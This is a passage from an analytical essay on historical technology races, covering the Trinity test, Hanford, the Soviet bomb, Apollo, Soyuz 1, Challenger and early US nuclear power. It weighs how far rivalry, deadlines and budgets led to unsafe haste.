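Rain arrived on the night of the test. If the bomb went off in a storm, the rain could bring down dangerous amounts of fallout on a small area. But if the project postponed the test to another day, Truman would start negotiating without knowing whether the bomb worked. After a forecast of workable but not ideal conditions, the organisers compromised by delaying the test from 4:00 to about 5:30 in the morning. Carr points out that this sacrificed some secrecy for safety, since more people would be awake to see the flash. The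 deadline set by the negotiations allowed a delay of an hour and a half, but perhaps not one of several days.

The cloud left a band of fallout about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide. The army's survey had missed the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson near one of the most contaminated places. The National Security Archive reports that they received an estimated 47 roentgens in two weeks, more than 30 times the allowable 1.4, yet this dose would not have triggered an evacuation. Doctors checked on the family over the following months and found them apparently healthy, but do not seem to have told them about the risk.

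Warren told Groves that no house his staff had investigated received a dangerous amount of dust, although the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard. He was much more alarmed in a private letter to Nolan, writing "Boy what a narrow escape" and adding that a steady wind would have caused many deaths. He recommended that any future test take place at least 150 miles from where people lived.

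The long-term harm is uncertain. The National Cancer Institute has estimated that the fallout could account for 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 per cent of all their cancers. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2023) used a model of winds and particles to calculate that traces reached 46 states within ten days.

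The Potsdam deadline helps explain why the organisers accepted doubtful weather. Warning people who lived nearby would have taken little time, but the organisers kept quiet to protect a military secret. Such secrecy also comes from conflict between states, and it kept people from objecting to the test because they did not know about it.

### The spare tubes at Hanford

DuPont, a private chemical company, built the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it took a fee of one dollar for the work. It therefore had almost nothing to gain commercially from its part in a race between states.

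The Chicago scientists had designed a reactor with 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, but DuPont built the first one, the B Reactor, with 2,004. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that some scientists complained of excessive caution. Alvin Weinberg (2004) writes in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that his colleague Eugene Wigner, the physicist behind the original design, wanted a quick and dirty way to make plutonium and thought DuPont was needlessly slow.

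On 26 September 1944 the operators started the reactor. It reached its intended power, then gradually shut down. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms when uranium splits and that absorbs the neutrons needed to keep the reaction going. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, a DuPont chemist recalls that xenon absorbed neutrons about 70 times as strongly as any substance then known. The remedy was to load more uranium. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004), George Bankoff, who also worked on the design, writes that the reactor ran steadily with around 1,950 tubes. If he is right, it needed about nine-tenths of the spare tubes.

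Several people have received the credit. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team, and says that a spare third was normal practice in chemical engineering. Others credit George Graves, a DuPont engineer, who thought the story had become partly myth. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *George Graves's Interview*, he describes a joint decision to keep a 10 per cent safety margin in the reactor's ability to sustain a reaction. Weinberg had heard that Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first reactor, suggested the larger number. Weinberg also explains that the original design was small because uranium was scarce in 1942, so the scientists were not simply reckless.

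One veteran recounts second-hand, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*, that DuPont's technical director asked Groves who would get the blame if the plant failed, and that Groves then asked how many more tubes he wanted. Babcock remembers that the change came just before parts were due to ship and that the lost time was acceptable.

The spare tubes are weak evidence that a state race can be careful, because they protected the supply of plutonium and so helped the project succeed. They guarded against a failed reactor more than they protected the public. Groves accepted a delay for the reactor but resisted planning for fallout, which could harm ranchers without setting back the bomb. Dafoe's account of competition predicts this difference, since competitors have a reason to keep the precautions that help them win.

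### Two deaths after the war

On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at Los Alamos, stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped a brick, which set off a burst of radiation, and he died the next month. In May 1946 his colleague Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold up the top half of a metal shell. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later.

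Germany and Japan had both surrendered, and nobody was waiting for the result of either experiment. The laboratory stopped doing such work by hand and moved to remote controls only after Slotin's death. These accidents suggest that some of the project's dangerous practices came from confidence and habit, and that a race is not to blame for every risk its participants take, although the war may still have formed the habits. Unlike at Trinity, the people taking the risk understood it and bore most of it themselves.

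### The Soviet bomb

Stalin had run a small atomic programme during the war. Two weeks after Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme and put Lavrenti Beria, the head of the NKVD security police, in charge. This is clear evidence for the timing test, because the American bombing was public and the Soviet response followed almost at once.

*John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a theoretical physicist, recounts that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American designs. Soviet scientists had ideas for a better bomb, but for their first test, on 29 August 1949, they copied the American plutonium weapon because they knew it worked. Copying it lowered the risk of a failed test, which mattered to Stalin, but did not make the work safer for the people producing the plutonium.

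Many workers at Mayak, a secret Soviet plant in the Urals, received enough radiation to make them chronically ill. From 1949 the plant discharged radioactive waste into the Techa river, and villagers downstream kept using the water without knowing the danger. No company was competing for a sale. The nuclear arms race probably explains the speed of the work better than it explains the indifference to the people harmed, because the Soviet state also treated workers and prisoners brutally on canals and in mines, where it had no foreign rival to beat.

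The United States then responded to the Soviet bomb. On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test and four days after Fuchs confessed, Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb.

### What the tests can settle

The firmest result comes from comparing the American and Soviet programmes. Both exposed people to serious danger in their hurry, and neither had a commercial competitor. Market competition is therefore not the only cause of a dangerous rush, but the comparison does not show whether companies would also rush without a rival state.

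The timing test works for the Soviet decision of August 1945 but would fail for the American decision of 1942, since the Germans had done nothing that year to provoke it. Compton's memo is better evidence because it records what he feared at the time.

The American and Soviet projects faced little outside restraint because each government was its own customer, operator and safety inspector, and secrecy shielded it from pressure by its own citizens. The American project did face some outside pressure, since Groves feared lawsuits and DuPont feared blame. The managers of Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, had more reason to fear Beria, who wanted them to produce plutonium.

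## The race to the Moon and the Space Shuttle

Apollo, the programme that landed the first people on the Moon in July 1969, is another American state project that some people now hold up as a model for AI. Like the Manhattan Project, it had a rival state and no commercial competitor. But the two states were competing for prestige rather than a weapon, and the public could watch the launches. Both the United States and the Soviet Union put crews into spacecraft that were not ready. Crew members died in both programmes, and each country then stopped crewed flights for at least a year and a half.

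### Why the deadline was 1969

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Six weeks later, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing an American on the Moon before the end of the decade. Earlier that year, he had given Apollo little of the extra money NASA requested, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* describes the pressure on him to overtake the Soviet Union, which had also launched the first satellite in 1957. The failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, days after Gagarin's flight, may also have influenced him, though the evidence for that is weaker.

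Kennedy picked a goal for which the Soviet lead would matter little. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's development of large rockets, advised that landing a crew would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so both sides would have to start almost from nothing. NASA aimed to land in late 1967 or early 1968 and kept the rest of the decade as a reserve for delays. James Webb, the head of NASA, first told Congress that the programme would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion, and it ended up costing about $25 billion.

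In late 1962 there was no solid evidence of a Soviet programme to land on the Moon. According to NASA, Soviet leaders had not yet committed to one and did not believe the Americans were serious. They committed only in August 1964. As with the German bomb, the Americans were racing a rival that had not started, although this time the Soviet Union's earlier successes were real and public.

### What Kennedy said in private

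On 21 November 1962, Kennedy and NASA's leaders discussed whether spending about $400 million more would bring the Moon landing forward by six months. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, which Dwayne Day later prepared from Kennedy's tape, the president called the programme "in a sense a race" and said that coming second by six months would be very serious. When Webb argued for a broader programme of space research, Kennedy replied, "I'm not that interested in space." He thought that only beating the Soviet Union could justify spending so much so quickly.

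This is unusually good evidence of a motive, because Kennedy was giving instructions in private. It also shows that a leader who wants to win a race may still listen to arguments for going more slowly. Webb doubted that the extra money would save much time, and expected a crash programme to run into repeated crises. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, warned of "a terrible disaster" if NASA landed people on a surface it knew nothing about. Kennedy agreed that any science needed for the landing should have the same priority as the landing itself.

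No company was trying to reach the Moon, and there were no customers to win by getting there. But NASA's suppliers had commercial reasons to want to go faster. McDonnell, which built the two-seat Gemini capsule in which astronauts practised for Apollo, wanted to spend $25 million a month. Webb allowed it $16 million. He told Kennedy that the company had engineers to spare from a fighter project and hoped to sell capsules to the Air Force. Boeing offered 7,000 workers for the first stage of the Saturn rocket, but NASA planned to use 3,900. These companies stood to profit from a race between states, but they had not started it, and NASA could turn them down.

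The deadline began to cut into testing in 1963. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, calculated that NASA might not land on the Moon until 1971 at its current pace. He dropped the crewed flights on the smallest Saturn rocket and reduced the planned uncrewed test flights of the largest, the Saturn V, from six to three. NASA eventually flew only two before putting a crew on board. Mueller made these cuts to meet the date Kennedy had set two years earlier, not in response to anything the Soviet Union did that year.

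### The offer to go together

Kennedy twice proposed a joint mission. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest when they met in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after Kennedy announced the goal. By September 1963 Kennedy had doubts about the project. On a recording released by the JFK Library (2011), he tells Webb that without a military use, going to the Moon would look like a stunt. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) cautions that he may have been at his least enthusiastic when the recording was made.

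Two days after that conversation, on 20 September, Kennedy asked at the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" (quoted by the JFK Library) and invited the Soviet Union to take part. Smith (1963) reported in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* that Soviet delegates seemed delighted. Khrushchev was less delighted, according to NASA, although his son later claimed that he had been coming round to the idea. Kennedy's assassination in November effectively ended the discussion, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

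An agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have removed the reason to hurry. They never reached one, partly because the Soviet Union did not want it while it was ahead, and partly because American legislators had funded a race and did not want to share the achievement.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside an Apollo capsule when a fire killed them. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* describes a cabin filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, with a lot of combustible material near electrical wiring. Many materials that hardly burn in air burn fiercely in those conditions. The board never conclusively identified what started the fire, but an electrical arc was the most likely cause. The inner hatch opened inwards, and the rising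 pressure held it shut. No fire or medical teams were standing by, because nobody had recognised the test as hazardous.

The capsule had many known faults. Its manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered it with 113 significant engineering changes still outstanding, and engineers ordered another 623 afterwards. Its flammable coolant leaked repeatedly, and some of the equipment was uncertified. The test team received 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the test and four more pages that morning. The board judged that these revisions did not contribute to the accident but arrived too late for people to learn them.

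This looks like rushed work, but none of the board's eleven findings mentions schedule pressure. The board blamed poor management and poor relations between NASA's centres and the contractor. Time's *Space Blind Spot* quotes NASA's deputy administrator complaining about North American's design and workmanship.

Better evidence of haste comes from before the fire. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* says that a NASA review led by Samuel Phillips, Apollo's director, had little confidence that North American would meet its commitments on schedule or performance. Astronauts had recommended 45 improvements, and North American acted on 39 of them. It put off the rest, including a new hatch, until later spacecraft, so the capsule still had the old hatch when the crew died. Without a deadline, NASA could have sent the capsule back to the factory and waited for a better one.

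The use of pure oxygen is harder to blame on the race. NASA had chosen it for earlier capsules because a single-gas system was simpler and lighter, and had used it safely. A congressional committee concluded that these successes had made NASA overconfident and complacent. Much the same confidence had led to the deaths of two physicists at Los Alamos after the Second World War.

### Soyuz 1

By early 1967 the Soviet Union had flown no crew for two years, while the United States had flown ten Gemini crews. The new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, had failed in all three of its uncrewed tests. The first spacecraft could not hold its position and blew itself up during its return. The second launch was aborted, but the escape rocket then fired and set off an explosion that killed at least one person. The third spacecraft came down on the Aral Sea with a hole burned through its heat shield.

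Soviet managers nevertheless chose an ambitious first crewed flight. Vladimir Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, three cosmonauts would follow in a second spacecraft, and two of them would spacewalk across to join him. He took off on 23 April 1967. One of his two solar panels failed to open, and the managers cancelled the second launch and ordered him home. The main parachute then stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground.

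Soviet leaders wanted a success in the year of the Russian Revolution's fiftieth anniversary. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident the flight would succeed but did not see strong enough grounds to object. This suggests that those involved persuaded themselves the risk was acceptable, and they may not have been ordered to ignore a known fatal fault.

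The three failed tests are enough to show that the flight was premature. Historians of the Soviet programme doubt much of a more dramatic story, which rests largely on the recollections of one former KGB officer. In that story, Gagarin and other engineers listed 203 faults in a memo that nobody dared to pass on, and Komarov accepted certain death so that Gagarin, his backup, would not have to fly instead. There is also no good evidence for the popular claim that Komarov died cursing the people who had sent him up.

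When Komarov took off, the Apollo fire had already grounded American crews for three months. If the Soviet managers had only wanted to keep pace, they could have used that time to fly another uncrewed test, but they seem to have treated it as a chance to catch up. They resemble the desperate follower in the model by Stafford and colleagues, although Soyuz was less likely to work than one would expect from that model.

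### The N1 and Apollo 8

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage. To save time and money, its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had decided not to build a test stand large enough for the complete stage, so engineers never fired it on the ground before launching it. They also could not test the engines they were going to fly, since each could fire only once. They tested a few from each batch and assumed the others were as good.

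All four N1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed while the first stage was burning. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before the American landing. Test-firing the full stage on the ground might have exposed some of the problems, particularly in how the engines affected one another. NASA also skipped test flights, but it fired the Saturn V's stages on the ground before launching them.

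The late Soviet start explains part of the hurry, and a shortage of money made it worse. Soviet designers also competed with each other, somewhat as firms do, even though there was no market. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, fell out with Korolev over which fuel to use and refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a maker of aircraft engines with little experience of rockets, whose engines were smaller, which was one reason the N1 needed so many.

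In 1968 NASA made the bold decision to send the crew of Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without the lunar module, the craft designed to land there. It had planned to test the module in Earth orbit on that December flight, but the module arrived in June with more than a hundred defects and could not be ready in time. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed the new mission in August.

American intelligence had meanwhile reported that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon, though not to land. Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, recalled hearing about such a report when his boss offered him the new mission. Low gave more weight to the delay to the lunar module in his account. The best-known Soviet flight of that year, the uncrewed Zond 5, went around the Moon and returned in September, too late to have prompted Low's proposal. It may have made it easier for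 NASA to give its final approval in November.

NASA needed a new plan because the lunar module was late, and it accepted such a risky one partly because it feared a Soviet first. The flight succeeded, but it was only the third launch of a Saturn V, and the second rocket had shaken violently and lost two engines in flight. Without a lunar module, the crew also had no spare engine to bring them home if the main one failed. NASA could have repeated an Earth-orbit flight or waited for the module, but either would have used up time before the deadline.

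### Twenty months without a crew

NASA flew no astronauts for about 20 months between the fire and the launch of Apollo 7 in October 1968. In that time it replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the combustible material, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen when the spacecraft was on the ground. NASA had stopped crewed flights while the race was still on, three months before the Soviet Union had an accident of its own.

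This was possible because a single agency controlled the American programme. Webb could ground every American astronaut, and no other American organisation could take NASA's place or win over its customers while it waited. If several companies had been racing to the Moon, each would have had to worry that the others would keep flying if it paused.

The inquiry was public but not very independent. *Chariots for Apollo* records that many reporters expected never to learn the full story, because most board members worked for NASA. Congress also held its own hearings, which made it hard to resume flying without visible changes. Yet publicity does not seem to have been essential, since the Soviet Union investigated Komarov's death largely in secret and still waited 18 months before flying another crew.

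But neither government could hide the death of a crew. In a contest for prestige, that makes a disaster worse and so lowers enmity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NASA valued a successful landing at 100, a Soviet one at 0, and another dead crew at −100. Its enmity would be 100/200 = 0.5, half of what it would be if a dead crew were no worse than losing. This may explain why the Soviet Union continued after three uncrewed failures it could keep secret but stopped after a death it had to announce.

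The pause also set NASA back less than it seems. NASA had nearly two years to spare in its schedule, and it kept working during the pause, launching two uncrewed Saturn Vs. NASA estimates that the fire delayed the overall schedule by more than a year, but adds that no lunar module could have landed until summer 1969. Without the fire, the landing might therefore have come little or no earlier. Apollo shows that a competitor can stop to fix a deadly fault when it has time to spare, but it is much weaker evidence that a competitor would stop if that meant losing the race.

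### Challenger

The Space Shuttle is a test of this account because NASA hurried again after the Moon race was over. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued for delaying the launch because cold weather could stop the joint's rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

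The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, traced the pressure on NASA back to its promise of routine, economical access to space. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, but even the nine it managed in 1985 were a strain. Some people at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Technicians had taken 45 of Challenger's parts from other shuttles because NASA had cut its spending on spares to meet its budget. NASA held the final top-level review for Challenger's flight while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so it could not consider the damage that inspectors later found in that shuttle's seals.

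The commission attributed part of the pressure to NASA's commitments to customers. NASA launched communications satellites for companies and usually let them change their launch dates without penalty. When one customer postponed its satellite, NASA had to rearrange the cargo on four flights. NASA also competed with Ariane, a European rocket. Before the accident, The Christian Science Monitor's *Cloudy future overshadows shuttle success* reported that NASA wanted to charge about $73 million for a full load to compete with Ariane, although a mission might cost $200 million or more. The Transportation Department wanted NASA to charge $150 million so that private launch companies could survive.

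But the Shuttle competed in this market with a large government subsidy, which Resources' *Space Transportation Policy* estimates at 50 to 75 per cent of the true cost of a flight. A company selling at those prices would have gone bankrupt. Hanushek (1985), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office, told Congress that a high Shuttle price could encourage private American companies to enter the launch business. The low price discouraged them instead, and the production lines for conventional American rockets had virtually closed by the time of the accident.

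Losing a competitor increased the pressure on the Shuttle program, although it normally gives the survivor some room to slow down. The government had chosen the Shuttle to carry its own satellites, including military ones, and now had few alternatives. The commission's recommendations, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, describe how this dependence created "a relentless pressure" to fly more often.

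NASA needed a high flight rate to justify the Shuttle to Congress. To illustrate with invented numbers, a fleet that costs $2.4 billion a year however often it flies would cost $100 million per flight at 24 flights a year, but $267 million at nine. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that NASA pursued 24 flights a year mainly to reduce the cost of each one, and it acknowledged that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure to do so. It described NASA as trying to become a "quasicompetitive business operation" and putting productivity ahead of safety.

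Schedule pressure explains only part of the accident. The House committee mostly blamed several years of poor technical decisions by managers who knew about the faulty joint and kept flying while they worked on a 27-month plan to fix it. The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch that day. Thiokol had a commercial reason to please NASA, which was considering a second supplier of boosters, but nobody has shown that this changed the company's advice.

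Some of the pressure came from the positions of the planets rather than from rivals or money. NASA planned to launch two planetary probes in May 1986, using boosters filled with volatile fuel. If it missed the date, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. It had already waived several safety requirements and left out improvements planned for a later version. After the Challenger accident, it allotted more than $75 million to make these boosters safer.

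Budget pressure was probably stronger than market pressure, since economic strain and schedule pressure continued after President Ronald Reagan moved most commercial satellites off the Shuttle and NASA no longer had to compete with Ariane for them. In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, after managers had again been trying to meet a demanding schedule, this time to build the International Space Station. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) that decisions by politicians and by NASA's own staff combined to cause both disasters.

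### Applying the four tests

The timing test gives a clear result for Kennedy's Moon landing goal, which he set six weeks after Gagarin's flight and explained in terms of the Soviet Union. The test works less well for later decisions, when NASA was usually responding to the deadline or to late equipment. Rivalry can lead a government to set a deadline, which can then cause hurry without any further move by the rival.

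Apollo also comes close to a real test of whether the hurry stops when the rivalry is removed. NASA flew five crews in the nine months up to and including the first landing, then only six more in the following three and a half years. It cancelled three further landings, mostly to save money. The hurry clearly ended when the race did. However, NASA won the race and met Kennedy's deadline on the same day, so we cannot tell from the slowdown whether the race or the deadline had mattered more. The Soviet Union kept launching the N1 for three years after losing, as one would expect of a programme that still had staff, factories and half-built rockets.

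Unlike Apollo, the Shuttle had no enemy to beat and only a weak commercial competitor. It shows that a government agency can still take dangerous short cuts if it has promised more than its budget allows. So even when a programme has a rival, the rivalry may not explain all of its haste. The Shuttle fleet was also grounded for 32 months after Challenger, a year longer than Apollo was after the fire. The Moon race may have shortened Apollo's pause, although redesigning and testing a booster may simply have taken longer than rebuilding a capsule.

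At the time of both American accidents, NASA set the schedule, ran the flights and judged whether they were safe, and no outside regulator had to approve a launch. Rivalry with the Soviet Union may help explain why nobody insisted on outside approval in the 1960s, but it does not explain well why the same arrangement was still in place in 1986, more than 16 years after the race ended.

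## Nuclear power stations

American nuclear power developed first under state rivalry and then under market competition. In the 1950s the government pushed for early civil reactors, largely because of rivalry with the Soviet Union, but most of the companies that it hoped would build or buy them held back. In the 1960s two manufacturers began a price war, and electricity companies ordered dozens of reactors far larger than any that had operated before.

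### A submarine reactor on land

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, took over the work of the wartime Manhattan Project in 1947 and held a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Navy wanted a reactor for submarines. Hyman Rickover, the captain in charge, favoured a light-water design, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Westinghouse built one for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*.

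In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that the atom could benefit all mankind, and proposed an international agency to share nuclear material for peaceful uses, a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the agency that now regulates American reactors, says that officials wanted civil nuclear power partly because a presidential commission had warned that fossil fuels might run short as early as 1975. But they worried more about falling behind other countries and handing the Soviet Union a propaganda victory. In August 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly and made a commercial nuclear industry an urgent national goal. The Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its grid two months earlier, though the American bill was already under way.

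The AEC chose Westinghouse, again working under Rickover, to design the first large civil reactor, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. It was a light-water reactor like the one in the *Nautilus*. General Electric developed its own light-water design, and the two companies came to dominate the market.

Light water may not have been the best choice. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) uses it as an example of technological lock-in, in which a possibly inferior technology wins because people adopted and developed it early. In an invented example, the first light-water reactor costs 100, the first gas-cooled one would cost 90, and costs fall by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles. After eight light-water reactors, the cost has fallen to about 73. Gas-cooled reactors would cost about 66 after eight, but no buyer wants to pay 90 for the first when light water costs 73. Nuclear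 Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* also says that light water was not the obvious choice and that gas-cooled reactors once seemed likely to dominate.

The Navy's choice also affected safety, because a submarine needs a compact reactor, and a compact core heats up quickly if it loses its water. Gas-cooled reactors containing large blocks of graphite heat up more slowly, but they have other dangers. An air-cooled British reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957.

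### Promoting and regulating the industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Years of secrecy had left most of the expertise inside the agency and its contractors, which was a practical reason to give it both jobs. But its officials then had to judge how much regulation the industry they were promoting could bear. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

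The AEC offered companies free research, subsidies and seven years' use of nuclear fuel without the normal charge. By August 1955 five power companies had announced plans for reactors, but most companies preferred to wait, because reactors cost more than coal plants and might have accidents. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the government build six reactors itself to keep the American lead. The House narrowly rejected their bill.

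Liability was another obstacle. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, and manufacturers told Congress that they could not go on without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. That same year, a study for the AEC by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, 12.5 times the cap.

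In the race models, enmity rises when a competitor would lose less from a disaster, so a cap on liability should encourage risk-taking. Fear of ruinous claims had been discouraging companies from building reactors, and Congress limited their liability to get reactors built. The law did benefit potential victims, since a bankrupt electricity company could not have paid them anything close to $560 million.

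### The price war

By the early 1960s the government's push had weakened. According to Walker, the Kennedy administration cared much more about space than about expanding nuclear power. Then Westinghouse sold two large reactors, in December 1962 and January 1963. General Electric had sold none since 1961.

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, and obtain its permits, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies sold twelve such "turnkey" plants over the next three years. Together they lost hundreds of millions of dollars before General Electric ended its offers in June 1966 and Westinghouse followed.

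American electricity companies ordered seven reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they ordered. Most of these companies were local monopolies, so they had little reason to fear that a rival would take their customers by building a reactor first. They bought reactors because they now looked cheap, demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years, and coal plants faced new costs for controlling pollution. The race was mainly between the reactor manufacturers, which also had to compete with coal companies that cut their prices to keep customers.

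To compete with coal, the manufacturers offered ever larger reactors, which cost less to build per unit of power. The reactor that Westinghouse sold in December 1962 was to produce 550 megawatts of electricity, more than twice as much as any then running. In 1966 General Electric sold two of 1,065 megawatts each to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, for its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Yet the industry still had experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. Oyster Creek, at 515 megawatts, did not begin commercial operation until 1969, and by then the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants.

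Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest American power companies, warned that General Electric had based its price for Oyster Creek on extrapolation rather than experience. Manufacturers had also relied on extrapolation to build larger coal plants in the 1950s, apparently with success, but by the late 1960s some of the biggest were running badly.

The AEC could issue a construction permit while technical questions about a plant were still open, as long as they were resolved before it received an operating licence. This let manufacturers sell reactors faster than researchers could test their safety systems. The AEC's regulatory staff grew only from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971.

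### Whether the emergency cooling would work

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat while running, and roughly 7 per cent of that, about 200 megawatts, immediately after shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water rushes out, the emergency cooling system has to spray or flood the core before the fuel melts or the metal tubes holding it become brittle enough to shatter.

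With small reactors, the AEC had relied on the containment building to hold in any radioactive material. By 1966 its experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. Public safety in such an accident would therefore depend on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a full-sized reactor.

The AEC appointed a task force of twelve, six of them from industry. Its chairman, William Ergen, privately warned that the report might be too optimistic. The report, published in October 1967, said that existing cooling systems were reliable enough but acknowledged that the containment might fail if those systems did not work. The AEC announced the report in a press release that left out its findings.

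The AEC was also building a small reactor in Idaho to test emergency cooling. Researchers had planned to begin tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the expected date was late 1974. Walker blames a poorly managed contractor, a redesign and stricter quality standards, as well as tight budgets caused by the Vietnam War and domestic programmes. The AEC also moved money to its favoured project, the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. Its annual spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million. Manufacturers refused to pay for much more of this research because they already considered their designs safe. Government budget officials asked why the AEC needed the research at all if it was already licensing reactors.

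In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a real reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. High-pressure steam blocked the coolant's path, and about 90 per cent of the coolant flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model had only one cooling loop, whereas a commercial reactor had two to four, which gave the water other routes to the core. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor. But the engineers' calculations, which were the main evidence that it would work, had not predicted the result.

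Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the fuel tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at about 1,370°C, or 35 minutes at about 1,065°C. Manufacturers had claimed that the tubes would hold below about 1,480°C. The tubes could also swell more than the industry's tests had suggested, which might block the flow of water.

The AEC tried to keep all this quiet, even from Congress at first. After the *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests in May 1971, the AEC issued interim rules in less than a month, before its own experts had finished their review. The rules limited the temperature of the tubes in an accident to about 1,260°C and required designers to assume that any coolant injected while the reactor was emptying would be lost. A few plants would have to cut their peak power by 2 to 8 per cent.

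Walker concludes that the AEC moved so quickly mainly for political reasons. More than 50 applications were waiting, some regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays. President Richard Nixon had also just endorsed the breeder reactor as a source of clean energy, and doubts about reactor safety threatened his plan.

The dispute continued despite the rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT in 1969, argued that the cooling systems were likely to fail in an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. The AEC opened a formal review of its rules in November 1971 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

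The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Ford and Kendall led the challenge for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Their side represented sixty citizens' groups and faced the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers and eighteen electricity companies. Ford and Kendall (1974) point out that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's outside safety advisers, insisted that the public should receive its advice only in written reports on which all its members agreed. That would have kept individual members' doubts out of the hearings.

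Other doubts came out anyway. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned before the interim rules appeared that nobody understood the cooling systems' performance well enough to base licences on it. William Cottrell, who ran Oak Ridge's nuclear safety programme, had told the AEC that his staff doubted the new temperature limit would always prevent brittleness. Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's director and a designer of the wartime reactors at Hanford, wrote that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. Many of the government's own experts therefore did not share the confidence that officials had expressed in public.

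In December 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit to about 1,200°C and added a limit on how much the tubes could corrode. When researchers first tested emergency cooling with nuclear fuel in the Idaho reactor, in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted. The designs were probably better than critics had feared. But by then about 70 commercial reactors held licences, and their owners had taken the risk without this evidence.

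### After the Commission was split

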